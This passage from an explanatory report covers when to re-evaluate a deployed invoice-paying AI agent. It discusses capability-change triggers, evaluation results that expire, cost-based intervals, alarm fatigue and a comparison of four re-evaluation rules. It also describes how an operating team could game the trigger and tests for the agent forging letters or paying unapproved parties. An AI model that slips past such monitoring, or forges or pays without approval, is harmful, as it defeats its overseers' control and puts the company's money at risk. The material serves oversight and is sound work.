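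Only a full evaluation should reset the count. If a quick test could reset it, the company would again be comparing each update only with the previous one. The full evaluation also has to check the agent against fixed limits, such as the 0.92 for forged letters, because increases compound across evaluations. If five evaluations in a row each found a horizon 1.9 times the previous one, the last agent's horizon would be about 25 times the original.

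### Results with an expiry date

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose treating an evaluation as evidence that loses its force over time, even if nobody has changed the system. Users adapt, the kind of work shifts and the data behind the test go out of date. An organisation should act on a decision *D*, such as letting an agent schedule payments, only while

Conf(*D* | *E*) > *τ*

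where Conf is its confidence that the evidence *E* justifies the decision. The threshold *τ* depends on how much is at stake and on which mistake would be worse. Srivastava and Sah don't recommend any values for it, but they require the organisation to choose one beforehand.

They illustrate the loss of force with a simple curve:

Conf(*t*) = Conf₀ × *e*^(−*λt*)

where Conf₀ is the confidence on the day of the evaluation and *λ* is the rate of decay. The evaluation is due for renewal when the curve reaches *τ*, after a time of ln(Conf₀ / *τ*) / *λ*.

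If confidence is read as a probability, which is one of the permitted readings, the cost comparison gives the invoice company a value for *τ*. The company should test again once the chance that its decision is wrong exceeds 4%, so *τ* is 0.96. If its confidence starts at 0.99 and falls by about 1% each month, the January result expires after three months. At 3% a month, the result expires after one.

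Srivastava and Sah want organisations to estimate the rate *λ* from data instead of choosing a convenient date. They expect a stable classifier to go years between renewals, and an agent in a changing market perhaps only weeks. But they have not tested the proposal in practice, and they call the curve illustrative. Estimates of the rate are rare and imprecise. The study of the interviewing agent Zara found that the agent's evaluation went out of date after about five weeks, with an interval of one to 21 weeks.

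The smooth curve is also wrong for sudden changes, as Srivastava and Sah acknowledge. In July, the invoice agent gained permission to make payments, and January's evidence about the harm it could do stopped applying that day. An expiry date works best for slow changes that nobody announces, such as the build-up of the agent's notes.

#### Setting the date from costs

The company can also get an expiry date from its costs. Suppose harmful changes that no other trigger catches happen *λ* times a year (now a rate of events), and each costs *h* dollars a year until an evaluation finds it. If the company evaluates every *T* years, a change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average. The total cost per year is

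*C*/*T* + *λhT*/2

which is lowest at

*T* = √(2*C* / (*λh*))

If an evaluation costs $10,000, one such change happens a year and the harm is $20,000 a year, the best interval is one year. If the harm is $200,000 a year, the best interval is 3.8 months. Because the formula takes a square root, a tenfold error in the harm changes the interval only about threefold. A company that can only guess the harm to the nearest power of ten can still rule out an interval of five years or five days.

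#### Numbers that are only examples

Thresholds from a published framework can look more authoritative than they are. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and classed only 14 as mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. Its own worked cases use three thresholds: a clinical agent may not rely on laboratory results more than 60 minutes old, an industrial agent's rate of unsafe actions may not exceed 0.02, and at least 95% of handoffs between agents or people must succeed.

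These values are illustrations, not recommendations. Anyone using such thresholds has to calibrate them for the particular system and check, on replayed or simulated records, how often they block something harmless and how often they miss something dangerous. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that evidence is right, since a new laboratory result can be wrong, and some old evidence, such as a record of a patient's date of birth, is still good.

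One of Mirto and colleagues' examples also has the resolution problem. The industrial agent makes 2 unsafe recommendations out of 25, a rate of 0.08, which is four times the threshold. Even if the recommendations were independent, which is unlikely within one session, the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.25. They therefore use the rate only to decide when to escalate or revalidate. They would immediately block any action that breaks a hard rule, whatever the rate.

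### Gaming and alarm fatigue

Measuring change from the last full evaluation prevents a vendor from avoiding the trigger by splitting one large update into ten small ones. The team that runs the agent could still stay below the trigger by putting less effort into prompting the new version, or by choosing the slope or the scoring program after seeing the results.

Srivastava and Sah leave this problem open, but they suggest some remedies from financial auditing. One is to have the results checked by people who don't benefit if the system stays in use. They also have different groups produce the evidence, verify it and set the threshold. In the invoice company, the accounts department could run the agent, internal audit could run the paired test, and the finance director could approve the trigger before anyone sees a score. A small company may not have three separate groups, but it can at least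 write down the trigger, the tasks and the analysis in advance.

False alarms cause a different problem, *alarm fatigue*, in which people tend to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. With monthly checks of ten abilities at a 5% false-alarm rate each, an unchanged agent will set off an alarm in about five months out of twelve. If one real change happens in the same year, only about one alarm in six is genuine. After three expensive evaluations that found nothing, the staff may well explain away the next alarm.

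Raising every threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the tests to miss more real changes. When one ability crosses its threshold, it is usually better for the company to repeat that test on fresh tasks and order a full evaluation only if the result holds up. About one false alarm in 20 recurs on the repeat, which leaves roughly one needless evaluation every four years. The drawback is that a change each test catches 80% of the time is caught by both only 64% of the time.

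The company shouldn't use this two-step response for outcomes on its forbidden list. There is no noise for a second test to remove if a new permission would let the agent pay an unapproved party, or if the agent successfully forges a purchase order for the first time.

### Four rules compared

The company could evaluate the agent again after a fixed amount of change, at regular calendar intervals, after any event on a list, or under a combination of these rules. In the table, the fixed-amount rule is the paired test with a trigger of 1.54, the calendar rule has a six-month interval, and the list includes new models, new permissions, higher limits and removed safeguards. The table assumes that January's evaluation is the starting point and that every full evaluation resets the baseline.

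| Rule | April: new model | July: permission to pay | October: accumulated notes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Yes | No | Yes if the pass rate has risen from 58% to 68%; narrowly no if it is 62% | Doesn't cover reach |
| Calendar | No | Yes, if the test comes after the change | No, not until January | Leaves changes untested for months |
| Listed events | Yes, before the switch | Yes, before the change | No | Misses anything without an event |
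| Combination | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the latest when the result expires | Costs the most |

Only the fixed-amount rule responds to the size of a change, and measuring that size requires a test. The rule detects April's change only after the company has run the new model on the tasks, so it protects the company only if the old model stays in use until then. In October, whether the rule requires a new evaluation depends on how much the notes have helped. At 62%, the agent's gain since April is slightly too small to require one, although its gain since January would have been large enough.

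A fixed schedule is the easiest threshold to administer and the hardest to dispute. Under the six-month rule, however, April's model would be in use for three months before anyone tested it.

A list of events catches the changes that matter most for reach before they take effect, but it can call for too many evaluations. Some coding scaffolds have several releases a week, which is too often for a company to run a full evaluation after each one. Lonkar suggests sorting changes into tiers by their possible consequences before testing them. Rewording a prompt might be low-impact, and changing how the agent retrieves memories might be medium-impact. A new permission to act outside the system, or a change to a financial workflow, would be high-impact.

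The combination is the best choice for the invoice agent because each part covers a gap in the others. It could read as follows:

- Before a new model goes live, the company runs the paired test, and a full evaluation unless the test rules out a 1.54-fold rise.
- Before granting a permission, raising a limit or removing a safeguard, the company recalculates the agent's reach and the largest possible loss, and tests any new route to a forbidden outcome.
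- Every month it runs the paired test on a copy of the agent with its current memory, always against the last full evaluation.
- Any full evaluation expires after four months.

Under this rule, the company runs a full evaluation in April, and the result expires in August. In July, evaluators send the agent forged letters in a copy of the payment system and see how far it gets, instead of repeating the 200 invoice tasks. The August evaluation covers the notes saved by then, and the monthly tests would detect a large gain from notes saved later. The company pays for three or four full evaluations a year, which cost $30,000 to $40,000 in total, plus the smaller tests.

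An agent that only drafts text for a person to check would not justify that expense. The company could drop the monthly tests, keep the list of events and treat each result as valid for a year. For an agent that could move millions, results would need to expire sooner and a smaller change would need to trigger a new evaluation.

To defend the rule, the company must be able to explain where each number came from. Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, with justifications that outside experts can review. The invoice company's list would include the four-month doubling time, the six-week evaluation, the slope of 0.6 and the five forged letters a year. It should mark which of these are measurements and which are guesses. The company can also use the list to see what to revise when the facts change. If the doubling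 time falls to 89 days, for example, the company should lower the trigger from 1.54 to 1.44 before it tests the next model.
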